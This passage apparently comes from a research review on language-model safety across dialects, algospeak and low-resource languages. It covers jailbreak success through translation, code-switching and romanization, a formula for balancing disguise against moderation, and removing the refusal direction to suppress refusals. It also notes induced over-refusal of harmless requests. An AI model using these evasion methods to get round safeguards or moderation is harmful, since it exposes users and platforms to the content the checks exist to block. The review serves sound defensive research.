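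All 17 reward models scored answers in standard English higher than the same answers converted by rules into African American English. A second comparison used 2,365 texts that people had written or spoken in African American English, paired with human translations into standard English. Six models scored the translations higher, nine scored the originals higher and two showed no significant difference. These texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models aren't built to score, so they don't overturn the first result. But the conversion rules may have lowered the scores as much as the dialect did. In an earlier evaluation of the spelling rules, African American English speakers rated the output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning and only 3.01 for sounding natural.

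Reward models also gave higher scores to standard English answers when the prompt was in African American English. Whether that harms users depends on what they want. One study that Mire and colleagues cite found that speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

### Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba

Nigerian Pidgin shares much of its vocabulary with English, while Yoruba, a language of West Africa, does not. Anyanwu and colleagues sent six models the same 400 harmful requests in all three languages, and two native speakers of each language rated a sample of the answers. The percentages below are in the order English, Pidgin, Yoruba:

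| Model | Refused | Harmful answers | Understood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69, 67, 55 | 13, 12, 6 | 98, 98, 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47, 37, 1 | 18, 23, 41 | 50, 55, 72 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 38, 36, 0 | 16, 31, 31 | 74, 68, 31 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 21, 8, 0 | 34, 46, 11 | 82, 50, 8 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 34, 27, 1 | 13, 28, 1 | 99, 87, 8 |
| Aya 101 | 5, 4, 0 | 60, 48, 25 | 68, 52, 28 |

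Qwen3's results show why it is useful to test both languages. It gave almost no harmful answers in Yoruba because it understood almost nothing. It understood most of the Pidgin requests, and its rate of harmful answers doubled in that language. Llama 3.3's rate also doubled in Pidgin, although its refusal rate fell by only two points. Familiar script and vocabulary helped these models understand Pidgin but did not fully preserve their safe behaviour. The researchers didn't count tokens, and common Pidgin words such as *wetin* ("what") may well split into several tokens, so fragmentation could still have contributed to the harmful answers.

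GPT-4o mini had the clearest gap in Yoruba. It refused 47% of the requests in English and 1% in Yoruba, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 18% to 41%. It must have understood at least that 41% of the Yoruba requests well enough to answer them.

Gemini 2.0 Flash understood more than nine in ten requests in every language and gave no more harmful answers in Pidgin or Yoruba than in English. A model can therefore understand a language well without giving more harmful answers in it. Anyanwu and colleagues can't say which part of Gemini's training was responsible, and they don't report how often any of the models refused harmless requests. Each percentage is based on about 120 answers, so differences of a few points mean little, but the doubled rates are probably real.

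In Pidgin, requests for cultural stereotypes and discrimination got harmful answers most often, at 44% across the six models. Many concerned Nigerian ethnic groups, so a model could have understood the words without recognizing the insult.

### Translated dialect and real dialect

Almost all the dialect text in these studies began as standard English. This matters most for the image-filter audit, because GPT-5.4 changed more than grammar when it rewrote the prompts. Its African American English version of the bedroom photo describes the bed as "all messed up", and in a harmless prompt about a skateboarder a "dynamic jump trick" became "a sick jump trick and stuff". The filter's score for the skateboarder prompt rose from 0.05 to 0.92. Words like "sick" may have caused the increase, and they belong to a stereotype of casual speech as much as to the dialect. Kim and colleagues had another model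 translate every prompt back into standard English and found that the meaning was preserved, but that check can't show whether a speaker of the dialect would have written the prompt that way.

The instructions in the refusal study are even less natural. Haq and Saldías list the particle *lah*, a dropped "I" and an emphatic *one* as the Singlish features they used, but their Singlish instruction has *leh* instead of *lah*, keeps the "I", and uses "one" only as a number. Their African American English instruction contains the garbled phrase "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response". Gemma might respond differently to real speakers of either variety.

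Anyanwu and colleagues used a native speaker for the Pidgin versions and had a native linguist correct machine translations for the Yoruba ones. They wrote more than half of the original requests themselves to reflect Nigerian politics, places and ethnic relations. *TukaBench* (2026), a test for African languages, found that requests with local names, institutions and situations exposed more safety failures than direct translations did. Tests that only translate American requests may therefore underestimate the risk.

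Researchers may prefer controlled rewriting because, when speakers write their own prompts, the dialect prompts will differ from the standard ones in content too, and a difference in refusals could come from either the content or the dialect. One solution is to collect text that speakers have already written, as *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) did with Singaporean forum posts for safety training, and have people translate it into standard English. The paired tweets in the reward-model study have this form. Any awkwardness from translation is then in the standard English text, where it is least likely to affect models because they have seen the most variation there.

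## Slang, euphemism and algospeak

Dialects change slowly, so a model can learn much of a dialect from old text. Other words can change within months, sometimes because their users want them to.

*Slang* is informal vocabulary. The definition in *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) adds that groups often use it to mark their identity or to keep outsiders out. A *euphemism* is a milder expression for something unpleasant or taboo. *Coded language* hides a meaning from people outside a circle, and *algospeak* hides it from automatic moderation while people can still follow it. The four differ mainly in purpose:

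| Kind | Purpose | Who should understand | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slang | Belonging | The group, and often others | "this song slaps" (is very good) |
| Euphemism | Politeness | Everyone | "passed away" (died) |
| Coded language | Secrecy | Insiders only | "the meeting" for a friend's surprise party |
| Algospeak | Avoiding moderation | Everyone except the software | "unalive" (kill, or dead) |

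People may use the same word for different reasons. A teenager may say "unalive" because a video platform might hide a post containing "suicide", because the plain word feels too harsh, or because their friends say it.

The kinds also differ in mechanism, or how a writer hides the meaning and a reader recovers it. A writer can give an existing word a new meaning (some people on TikTok say "accountant" for a sex worker), alter a spelling ("dr*g"), use a sound-alike ("seggs" for sex) or replace a word with an emoji. Purpose and mechanism vary independently, so a moderator can't tell why someone used a word just from knowing that it is a sound-alike.

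### Ordinary tokens with a new meaning

"I work as an accountant" is spelled the same whether the writer prepares tax returns or sells sex, so changing the tokenizer can't help a model tell the two apart. The model needs to know that "accountant" can mean a sex worker and work out from the context which meaning applies.

This makes such words a good test of the explanations for safety gaps:

| Explanation | Prediction for an ordinary word with a new meaning |
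| --- | --- |
| Token fragmentation | Little or no effect, because nothing splits |
| Poor comprehension | Fewer refusals, but only where the model doesn't know the meaning, and many answers off topic |
| Gaps in safety training | Fewer refusals even where the model knows the meaning |

In a broader version of the token account, models refuse largely because they see particular words, such as "kill". Refusals should then fall whenever a writer replaces those words, even with a word that the tokenizer doesn't split. Such models would also tend to refuse harmless sentences that contain those words, such as "Work is killing me today."

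A researcher could separate these explanations by asking a model what each term means, then sending it the same harmful requests in plain words and in the terms it defined correctly. Ignorance of the vocabulary couldn't explain any difference in refusals. None of the studies below ran this test. Most of them measure whether a model detects or defines these terms, so their results apply more directly to guard models than to chatbot refusals.

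### Being understood and avoiding detection

A writer who disguises too little gets caught, and one who disguises too much confuses the audience. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, turn this trade-off into a formal model. They use *modulation*, d, for the amount of disguise. Understandability, U(d), is the share of readers who recover the original meaning, and detectability, D(d), is the probability that a detector flags the message. Both should fall as d rises. They model the fall in understanding as an S-shaped curve:

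U(d) ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

α sets how steeply understanding falls as disguise increases, and β is the amount of disguise at which half of readers no longer understand the message. Readers who share more background with the writer have a higher β. A message's *individual majority understandable modulation* is the smallest amount of disguise d at which fewer than half of readers understand it. The average over many messages is the *majority understandable modulation* (MUM).

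The two curves balance at the d that maximizes

U(d) × (1 − D(d)),

which is roughly the chance that a message is both understood and missed by the detector. Suppose that the curves are equally steep (α = 2), that detection drops to half at two altered words, and that understanding drops to half at four. The best choice is then three altered words, where 88% of readers understand and 88% of messages get through, giving a product of 78%. If readers are instead lost at two words and the detector at four, the best choice is still three, but the product is only 1.4%. Algospeak can therefore work only where readers outlast the detector, and a platform doesn't need a perfect detector to make it useless.

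Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 English sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long. GPT-4o picked the words that most led it to classify each sentence as misinformation, and a researcher altered them one after another, up to about half of the sentence. Doing this at five levels with seven strategies, from misspellings to emoji and code words, gave 700 items. Seven language models then judged whether each item contained misinformation and tried to reconstruct the altered words.

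Code words had the largest effect on detection. Depending on the model, half of the statements escaped detection with between 1.7 and 3.7 code words. Misspellings that produced a nonsense word had very little effect. For six of the seven models, the estimated number needed for half of the statements to escape was five, the most tested, or higher. Fragmentation predicts the opposite, since misspelling splits a word into pieces, while a code word may leave the tokens quite ordinary.

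However, the models' ability to reconstruct the originals fell below half even sooner, at between 0.5 and 1.2 code words. Putting the published curves for GPT-4o mini into the formula gives a product that never exceeds about 3%. Poor comprehension explains this result well, because replacing a sentence's key words with arbitrary ones leaves no misinformation that a model could recognize.

The results were more worrying for one kind of altered spelling, where Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast could reconstruct most of the altered words even when they flagged fewer than half of the statements. Claude's reconstruction rate never fell below half, but it flagged fewer than half of the statements beyond about 3.3 altered words. These models could recover the meaning but didn't use that ability when judging the message. The training-coverage account would predict this, although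 the difference in instructions may explain some of it, since only the reconstruction task told the models to look for altered words.

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. No people took part, so "majority understandable" here means understandable to language models. A researcher invented the code words, whereas real ones such as "unalive" spread because a large audience has learned them, and people would presumably still understand those under much heavier disguise. Each curve is based on six points and 20 sentences. The paper also gives GPT-4o mini's detection threshold for code words as 2.71 in one place and 3.70 in another, and its main chart bases the MUM on detection although the formal definition uses understanding. The overall trend is more reliable: with more disguise, detection fell significantly in 42 of 49 combinations of model and strategy, and understanding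 fell significantly in 33.

### Teaching a model the mechanisms

Lists of terms go out of date, but the ways of making new ones may change less. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, therefore classify *indirect linguistic encoding*, their umbrella term for algospeak, euphemism and similar disguises, by mechanism alone. Their taxonomy leaves out the writer's purpose and the topic. It has 11 classes and 33 subclasses:

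| Class | How a reader recovers the meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Altered spelling | Recognizes the word despite changed characters |
| Sound-alike | Says it aloud |
| Compression | Expands an abbreviation, such as DV for domestic violence |
| Formal encoding | Reverses a rule, as in Pig Latin |
| Reassigned sign | Knows the new meaning of an existing word or number |
| Word formation | Takes apart a coinage such as "covidiot" |
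| Alias | Knows whom a nickname refers to |
| Circumlocution | Infers the subject from a euphemism or vague description |
| Metaphor and metonymy | Follows a likeness or association |
| Pictures and symbols | Interprets an emoji |
| Another language or script | Translates or transliterates |

The classes can overlap, and 14.8% of the 1,737 instances the researchers found used more than one mechanism. The last class includes spellings that resemble Arabizi, which millions of people use for ordinary writing, so the mechanism alone can't identify evasion.

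The researchers tested whether a description of these classes helps a model find coded posts. Two annotators labelled 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts, and found coded language in 44.8% of them. Three models then classified the posts with the new taxonomy in the prompt, with one of four older taxonomies, or with none. The table compares the new taxonomy with no taxonomy, in percent:

| Model | Coded posts found, none | Coded posts found, new taxonomy | Ordinary posts flagged, none | Ordinary posts flagged, new taxonomy |
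| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 60 | 77 | 7 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 80 | 9 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 67 | 73 | 10 | 10 |

The new taxonomy raised accuracy by 5.8 points for GPT-5.4, 3.0 for DeepSeek and 1.0 for Claude. Two of the older taxonomies made all three models less accurate than they were with no taxonomy, perhaps because the models treated an incomplete list as complete. The new taxonomy also raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points on 800 Chinese restaurant and shop reviews from Google Maps, though it had not been adapted to Chinese.

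The taxonomy describes mechanisms rather than listing current terms, so the gains suggest that the models could already decode many of the posts they had missed. GPT-5.4's detection of posts with formal encodings rose from 59% to 95%. This resembles the earlier finding that models could reconstruct words in messages they failed to flag. In both cases, the models failed partly because they did not check for disguised wording.

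In real moderation, a much larger share of flags would be wrong than in this test, because the researchers deliberately oversampled posts likely to contain coded language. If 1% of 10,000 posts were coded, GPT-5.4 with the taxonomy would find 77 of the 100 coded posts and flag about 990 ordinary ones, so only 7% of its flags would be correct. Its false-alarm rate may be lower on random posts, since some of the ordinary posts in the test contained suspicious-looking terms. Firoozfar and colleagues recommend the method for first-stage screening but say it cannot justify automatic enforcement.

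### Words newer than the model

A language model learns vocabulary from text collected before a *training cutoff*, and people keep coining words after that date. Algospeak changes especially fast because a term stops working once moderators learn it.

The best measurements of this drift come from ordinary new words in Korean. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, dated 4,271 of them and asked 21 models to define words from before and after each model's cutoff, either from the word alone or with one sentence that used it. The table gives the percentage of exact definitions:

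| Models | Word alone, before cutoff | Word alone, after cutoff | With a sentence, before cutoff | With a sentence, after cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 commercial models, average | 34.7 | 11.1 | 51.7 | 31.2 |
| 8 open models, average | 11.1 | 1.1 | 31.4 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.5 | 19.5 | 70.0 | 41.5 |

Even the commercial models failed to define about two thirds of the words that were older than their cutoffs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *KoNeoBench*, where nine models, most of them released between 2024 and 2026, typically scored 30 to 50 out of 100 on 1,785 words that had appeared in Korean news since 2020. The researchers conclude that the cutoff can't be the only cause and that rarity probably matters too. A word coined a month before the cutoff has had little time to appear in the training text.

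Retraining a model more often would therefore help less than one might expect. Context helps more, and one sentence of it nearly tripled the commercial models' score on words newer than their cutoffs, though they still couldn't define two thirds of those words. Recognizing that a word fits was much easier than defining it. When asked to choose which of four words filled a gap in a sentence, the commercial models were right 83.3% of the time on words newer than their cutoffs. A filter may need only this weaker ability, since it has to notice that a message concerns self-harm but doesn't have to define the words in it.

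### Updated lists, retrieval and context

A developer can respond to new terms by updating a word list, fetching current definitions for the model, or relying on the model to judge each message from its context.

#### Word lists

Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, show why word lists work poorly for ambiguous words. One common English word that is also slang for an opioid appeared in 5,895 tweets from September 2022, of which only 28 were about opioids. A list that includes the word produces more than 200 false alarms for each correct match, and one that omits it finds none of the 28. GPT-5 found 25 of the 28 and wrongly flagged five other tweets, all of which the human annotator had marked as unsure.

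The researchers then simulated new slang by replacing drug terms with the names of Pokémon, creatures from a video game, in 80 tweets about opioids. They did the same to the matching words in 80 unrelated tweets. A word list from the US Drug Enforcement Administration caught at least 95% of the opioid tweets before the change and 10% afterwards. Four language models still found 58.7% of the altered opioid tweets on average, and 98.1% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids. The test was probably easier than real moderation, because the researchers chose the tweets by hand and half of them were about opioids.

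#### Retrieval

*Retrieval* means looking up relevant documents and adding them to the model's prompt. In *From Utterances to Networks* (2026), a model receives an online community's glossary, the surrounding conversation and a new message, and lists the glossary terms that the writer used in their slang sense. Editors can update a glossary in minutes without retraining the model, and the model can still treat a word as literal. But someone has to notice a new term before adding it, so retrieval has the same delay as word lists.

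Adding definitions to a prompt doesn't guarantee better judgment. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to their prompts, agreement with community members improved for some systems and worsened for Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, improved the most, but mainly by becoming more lenient. After a note that reclaimed slurs do not break the rules, its average estimate of the probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for hateful ones. A glossary entry that gives a word's harmful meaning could have the opposite effect, making a model more likely to flag anyone who uses the word.

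#### Context

Contextual judgment handles new terms best in these tests, but its false positives are the hardest to remove because they don't come from misreading. Carpenter and colleagues count a tweet that calls for more money to fight the overdose crisis as opioid-related, which is correct for their purpose of tracking public discussion. A platform that deleted every such tweet would silence health workers and people in recovery. Carpenter and colleagues strongly oppose using their method for automated censorship or to profile individuals.

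Algospeak makes this problem worse because some of the people who need to avoid filters are those the filters were meant to protect. A survivor of abuse may use abbreviations, and a sex educator may write "seggs", so that a platform doesn't hide their posts. A system that treats disguise as evidence of bad intent would penalize both. To distinguish them from people with harmful aims, the system has to judge the writer's purpose, which it can't determine from the topic or the way a word is disguised.

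A chatbot, unlike a post filter, can ask the user for clarification. In *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) worked with ten mental-health experts in Singapore to design a test of responses to indirect expressions of distress. The experts pointed to fast-changing youth terms such as "sewer slide" for suicide, and to ordinary words with new meanings, such as "barcode" for self-harm scars. They stressed asking a follow-up question when a single message leaves the situation unclear, and cautioned that refusal or referral to a crisis line is not always right. A refusal could be the most harmful reply to someone who writes that a friend has talked about "unaliving" himself.

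Experts also disagree about what a good reply contains. Six practitioners labelled the same 30 messages by intent, function and recommended response. On average, the labels overlapped by only 51% between any two peer supporters and 55% between any two clinicians. Tan and colleagues then built an automated profile of each practitioner's standards and used it to score the same set of answers from GPT-5.6 Terra. The share of answers that met every requirement ranged from 64.8% under one peer supporter's profile to 90.5% under another's, partly because some profiles required more.

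## Which forms weaken refusal most, and what happens inside the model

Most researchers have tested one or two written forms at a time, each with their own models, requests and definition of success, so their figures can't be compared to find the form that weakens refusals most. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) attempted a direct comparison in *Minionese*. They changed the same requests in four ways, sent each version to the same three models, and then examined the models' internal activations to find out why refusals failed.

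### Four changes to the same requests

They started with 385 harmful English requests from a public test set. GPT-5.4 wrote a harmless twin for each one, with the same structure and length, and human reviewers checked the twins. The test covers 18 languages in four tiers, according to how much training text exists. Tier 1 includes English, Chinese and French, and Tier 4 consists of Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese. Google Translate produced all the translations. The four changes were:

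- **Translation** of the whole request.
- **Repeated translation** into the language, back into English, and into the language again.
- **Code-switching**, which keeps the sentence in English and translates only the words that distinguish the harmful request from its twin.
- **Romanization** of the translated request. French and Spanish already use Latin letters, so the researchers put these into Cyrillic instead.

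They tested Llama 3.1 (8B), Qwen 2.5 (7B) and Aya Expanse (8B), a multilingual model. Where the paper gives figures for the same model and language, the differences between forms are large. These are "attack success rates" in percent:

| Model and language | Translated | Translated repeatedly | Romanized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aya Expanse, Korean | 14 | 51 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 15 | 48 | 99 |

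Attack success reached 97% with romanized Chinese on Llama and 84% with romanized Arabic on Aya. With plain translation, success depended mostly on the language's tier. On Llama, it averaged about 8% in Tier 1 and over 70% in Tiers 3 and 4.

Code-switching varied less between tiers. Its rates for Yoruba and Zulu were 62% on Aya and 82% to 85% on Llama. Ifebi and colleagues say it dominates the other changes in Tier 4, but in their own results for Llama, plain translation had higher rates, at 100% in Yoruba and 97% in Zulu.

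They also report that the share of language and form combinations in which Llama mostly refused fell sharply between Tiers 2 and 3, from 75% to 31% (apparently from 12 of 16 to 5 of 16). Each of these tiers has only four languages, so the choice of languages could account for much of the drop.

Romanization almost never bypassed refusals in French, Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that whether romanization weakens refusals depends on a language's script, not on how much training text it has.

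### What the success rate counts

The researchers discarded incoherent answers, then counted each remaining answer as a success unless WildGuard, an automatic classifier, labelled it a refusal. An answer passed the coherence check if a program identified its language as English or the target language, it had at least 20 characters, and most of its characters were valid. A fluent answer about the wrong subject would pass this check.

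Nearly all the answers did pass, which Ifebi and colleagues wrongly take as confirmation that the non-refusals were genuine safety failures. In the Arabizi study, most of GPT-4's non-refusals were misreadings or bare translations, and the models here are far smaller. The romanized Chinese also had no tone marks, which made it harder to read.

The code-switching score has its own flaw, because only the harmful words are in the other language. The harmless version of one prompt reads "Write a letter encouraging peace and support toward a specific group or individual". The harmful version differs only in the words between "letter" and "a specific group", which the researchers translated. A model that can't read those words gets the same English text from both versions. If it answers the harmful one with a friendly letter, this counts as a successful attack. The steady rate across tiers may therefore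 combine real safety failures in languages the models read well with misreadings in languages they don't.

The harmless twins could have helped to settle this, because a model that gives much the same answer to a harmful request and its twin has probably missed the difference. But Ifebi and colleagues report no results for the models' answers to the twins.

The near-zero rates for romanization are a separate problem, and seem more likely to come from a processing error than from romanization itself. Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic already use Latin letters, so romanizing them should change little except perhaps the accents. Yet Qwen failed to refuse 75% of the translated requests in Yoruba and 90% in Scottish Gaelic, but 0% of the romanized versions in either language. Missing accents could make Yoruba harder to read, but they would hardly make a model that seldom refuses start refusing everything.

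The reported differences from English are also inconsistent with other results. Ifebi and colleagues report that Qwen's success rate for romanized Russian was 48 points below its English baseline, which is possible only if it answered at least 48% of the English requests. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same classifier on a similar set of requests and found that the same model complied with 9.6% in English.

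Two findings hold up. Refusals fall steeply in poorly supported languages, as Wang and colleagues also found, with almost the same figure for Qwen in Yoruba (74%). Romanized Korean, Chinese and Hindi also removed nearly all refusals from at least some of these models. It is unknown whether the models then gave harmful help, so *Minionese* can't establish that romanization is the most dangerous form. The idea that Latin-script languages are immune rests on the figures that look like errors.

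### The refusal direction

While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called its activations. One can think of the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these points over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

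r = (average activation for harmful instructions) − (average activation for harmless instructions)

They did this for every layer and for each of the formatting tokens that follow the user's message. They kept the r that had the most effect on refusals and the least on other behaviour. This is the *refusal direction*. Its strength in a new request with activation x is

score(x) = x · r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1.

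Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and harmful instructions averaged (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). Then r = (4, 0) and r̂ = (1, 0), so the score is the first number. A request at (4, 9) scores 4.

A difference between averages could be a by-product of refusing rather than its cause, so Arditi and colleagues tested the effect of changing the activations. Adding r made 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that this could be dangerous. Removing the direction of r from the activations stopped most refusals of harmful requests.

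Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, though steering a model along any of them had much the same effect.

### Two ways to fail

Suppose now that a model refuses when the score is above 3. These are invented average scores:

| Requests in | Harmful | Harmless | What happens |
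| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 5 | 1 | The model refuses the harmful ones |
| Language A | 2.5 | 0 | The two kinds differ, but neither reaches 3 |
| Language B | 1 | 1 | The two kinds look the same |

A model can fail to refuse harmful requests in a given language for two different reasons. In an *activation failure*, the model's activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal. In a *recognition failure*, the activations contain no usable sign of harm. Both look the same from outside, but an activation failure may need only a small adjustment, while a recognition failure needs a model that understands the language better.

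Experiments in English show that a model can internally represent an instruction as harmful and still answer it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found harmfulness encoded mainly in the activations at the last token of the user's instruction, and refusal at the last token of the whole input, after the formatting tokens. When a model answered a harmful instruction, its activations at the end of the instruction still resembled those for harmful instructions it refused.

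They also asked the model whether harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, but strengthening the refusal direction didn't. This suggests that the harmfulness direction represents the model's judgment of whether a request is harmful, while the refusal direction mostly produces the refusal.

### Evidence from poorly supported languages

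Ifebi and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish harmful requests from their harmless counterparts. In Tiers 1 to 3, the probes' area under the ROC curve (AUC) was at least 0.85 from the early layers on, even in languages where refusals often failed. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell towards chance in the late layers.

They also measured how far apart the two groups lie, using the *silhouette score*. For each request, a is its average distance from its own group and b its average distance from the other group:

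silhouette = (b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

The score is averaged over all requests, and a value near 0 means the groups overlap. Separation was good in Tiers 1 and 2, declined from Tier 3 onward, and was close to zero or negative in Guaraní.

They conclude that activation failure is the main problem in Tier 3 and that recognition also fails in the lowest tier. They propose that romanization destroys the sign of harm before it reaches the refusal mechanism, and that code-switching disrupts how the model identifies the language. But the probe and separation results come only from translated requests, so these two explanations are untested. Ifebi and colleagues leave a direct check of the code-switching explanation to future work.

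Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) make the strongest case for activation failure in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They tested Qwen 2.5 (7B), Gemma 2 (9B) and Llama 3.1 (8B) in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in well-supported languages and 43.9% in poorly supported ones. In the poorly supported languages, the models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests.

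Aziz and colleagues computed one harmfulness direction from ten well-supported languages. It still separated harmful from harmless requests in the other languages, with an AUC above 0.85 in most. But the scores in those languages were lower, as in Language A, and adding more of the direction restored many refusals.

They turned this into a repair that leaves the model's weights alone. A small classifier reads the activations and decides whether a request is harmful. If so, the system adds the direction, and otherwise it removes it. They calibrated the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language. The table shows the refusal rate for harmful requests minus that for harmless ones, averaged over six poorly supported languages:

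| Model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 15.3 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 60.1 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 26.6 | 41.5 |

The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 94% were harmful requests that the classifier labeled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier caught but the model answered anyway, despite the added direction. The three models are similar in size but don't share one weakness. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its conclusion, which is only that a complete absence of harm information can't explain many of the failures.

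Aziz and colleagues may also underestimate recognition failure. Their harmful and harmless requests come from different collections, so a classifier could partly separate them by topic or style. The twins in *Minionese* share their length and structure, so they differ mainly in meaning. That may be why its probes came close to chance in Yoruba, while Aziz and colleagues found every language far above chance. The two teams also looked at different layers, so their results aren't directly comparable.

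### Does the refusal direction carry over between languages?

Wang and colleagues computed the refusal direction from English requests and removed it while models answered harmful requests in 13 other languages. Refusals fell sharply in nearly all of them. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in almost every language. Adding the English direction cut Gemma 2's compliance from 58% to 28% in Yoruba and to zero in most other languages. These models appear to use much the same refusal mechanism in every language in which they refuse reliably.

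One proposed explanation for the remaining failures is that harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated outside English. The reported numbers fit this only loosely, since better separation doesn't always come with more refusals. Llama 3.1 separated the two kinds of request better in Yoruba than in German (silhouette scores of 0.32 and 0.22), but it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

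Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little support. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the procedure on Qwen 2.5 (14B):

| Language | Harmful requests not refused | After adding the English direction | Silhouette score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 4.9% | | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
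| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

She also computed a direction from each language and removed it. A raw increase would be misleading here, since the rate in Tajik can rise by only 8 points, so she reports the share of the possible increase:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

By this measure, the English direction had a strong effect in every language (Δ is about 0.8 in Bashkir and 0.9 in Tajik), and the Belarusian direction worked in every language except Bashkir. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no effect even on their own languages. This is unsurprising, because when a model almost never refuses, as in Tajik, there are few refusals from which to compute a direction.

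Ivanova concludes that directions from such languages don't reliably affect any language, but in her table, removing the Tajik direction raised the rate in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, a Δ of about 0.63. A safer conclusion is that these directions are weak and uneven. The study covers one model, and she doesn't speak the three languages, so she checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

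None of these studies computed a refusal direction from romanized or code-mixed requests. The English direction had at least some effect in every language they tested, so it would probably affect Hinglish too, but it is unclear whether ordinary Hinglish scores high enough to trigger a refusal.

### What survives in mixed and romanized text

The nearest evidence on Hinglish concerns truthfulness instead of harm. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) had three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions about short passages in Hindi, English and Hinglish. Singh trained probes on the Hindi or the English activations to detect answers that the passage didn't support, then tested them on Hinglish, where their AUC was between 0.88 and 0.99. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the probe's AUC was at most 0.05 below that of a probe trained on Hinglish.

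A useful internal signal can therefore persist when languages are mixed, but the test text was easier than what people type. A program replaced up to 40% of the content words in Hindi passages with English ones and kept the Hindi grammar. The passages came from standard Hindi datasets, so the remaining Hindi words were presumably in Devanagari. Probes trained on Hindi did better than those trained on English in every comparison, as one would expect for text that was still mostly Hindi.

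The labels are doubtful too. An answer counted as faithful if it shared enough words with a reference answer. By this rule, 61% of Mistral's answers were faithful in English but less than 1% in Hindi (17 of 2,242). A drop that large suggests the rule rejected many correct answers, for example those given in the wrong language. With so few faithful Hindi answers, the AUC for that model is also uncertain.

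Two smaller findings count against the claim in *Minionese* that romanization wipes out meaning. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) found no clear difference between native and romanized script in how well models understood questions that mix English with Bengali, Hindi, Marathi or Urdu. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) shows that romanized word pieces appear in the upper layers when models transliterate words, so Latin spellings of these languages are already part of the models' internal processing.

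In hate-speech detection, *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) reports that every model was more consistent on Roman Urdu and on Urdu mixed with English than on Urdu in its own script. This finding rests on one dataset for each form, and one of the two has labels for emotion, not harm. IndicJR's results also suggested safer behaviour in Latin letters, though its test contained no harmful requests. Models probably still lose meaning in languages they read poorly in Latin letters, such as Kannada.

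### Weighing the explanations

Mismatched generalization explains the most evidence. In many languages, the models' activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, the same direction controls refusal, and a few dozen examples restore part of the missing behaviour. This is what we would expect if safety training had taught a general mechanism that responds mainly to well-supported languages. The Hinglish repair by Aswal and Jaiswal, which taught a model to answer respelled requests as it answers English ones, also fits this explanation.

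Poor comprehension explains the results at the bottom of the scale, including those for Guaraní and probably many of those for Yoruba and Zulu. It may also explain many of the "successes" with romanization and code-switching in *Minionese*.

The evidence on tokenization is thin because none of these studies of model internals counted tokens. Where a probe still detects harm, splitting words into more tokens can't have erased the signal. It could still lower the score, and Aziz and colleagues did observe lower scores. Comparing the scores of requests that have the same meaning but split into different numbers of tokens would test this.

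### From small models to current systems

Researchers need a model's weights to read its activations, so nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Compliance rates vary widely even among these models. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 complied with 25% of harmful requests in Japanese and Gemma 2 with 5%, so these percentages are a poor guide to how any other model would behave.

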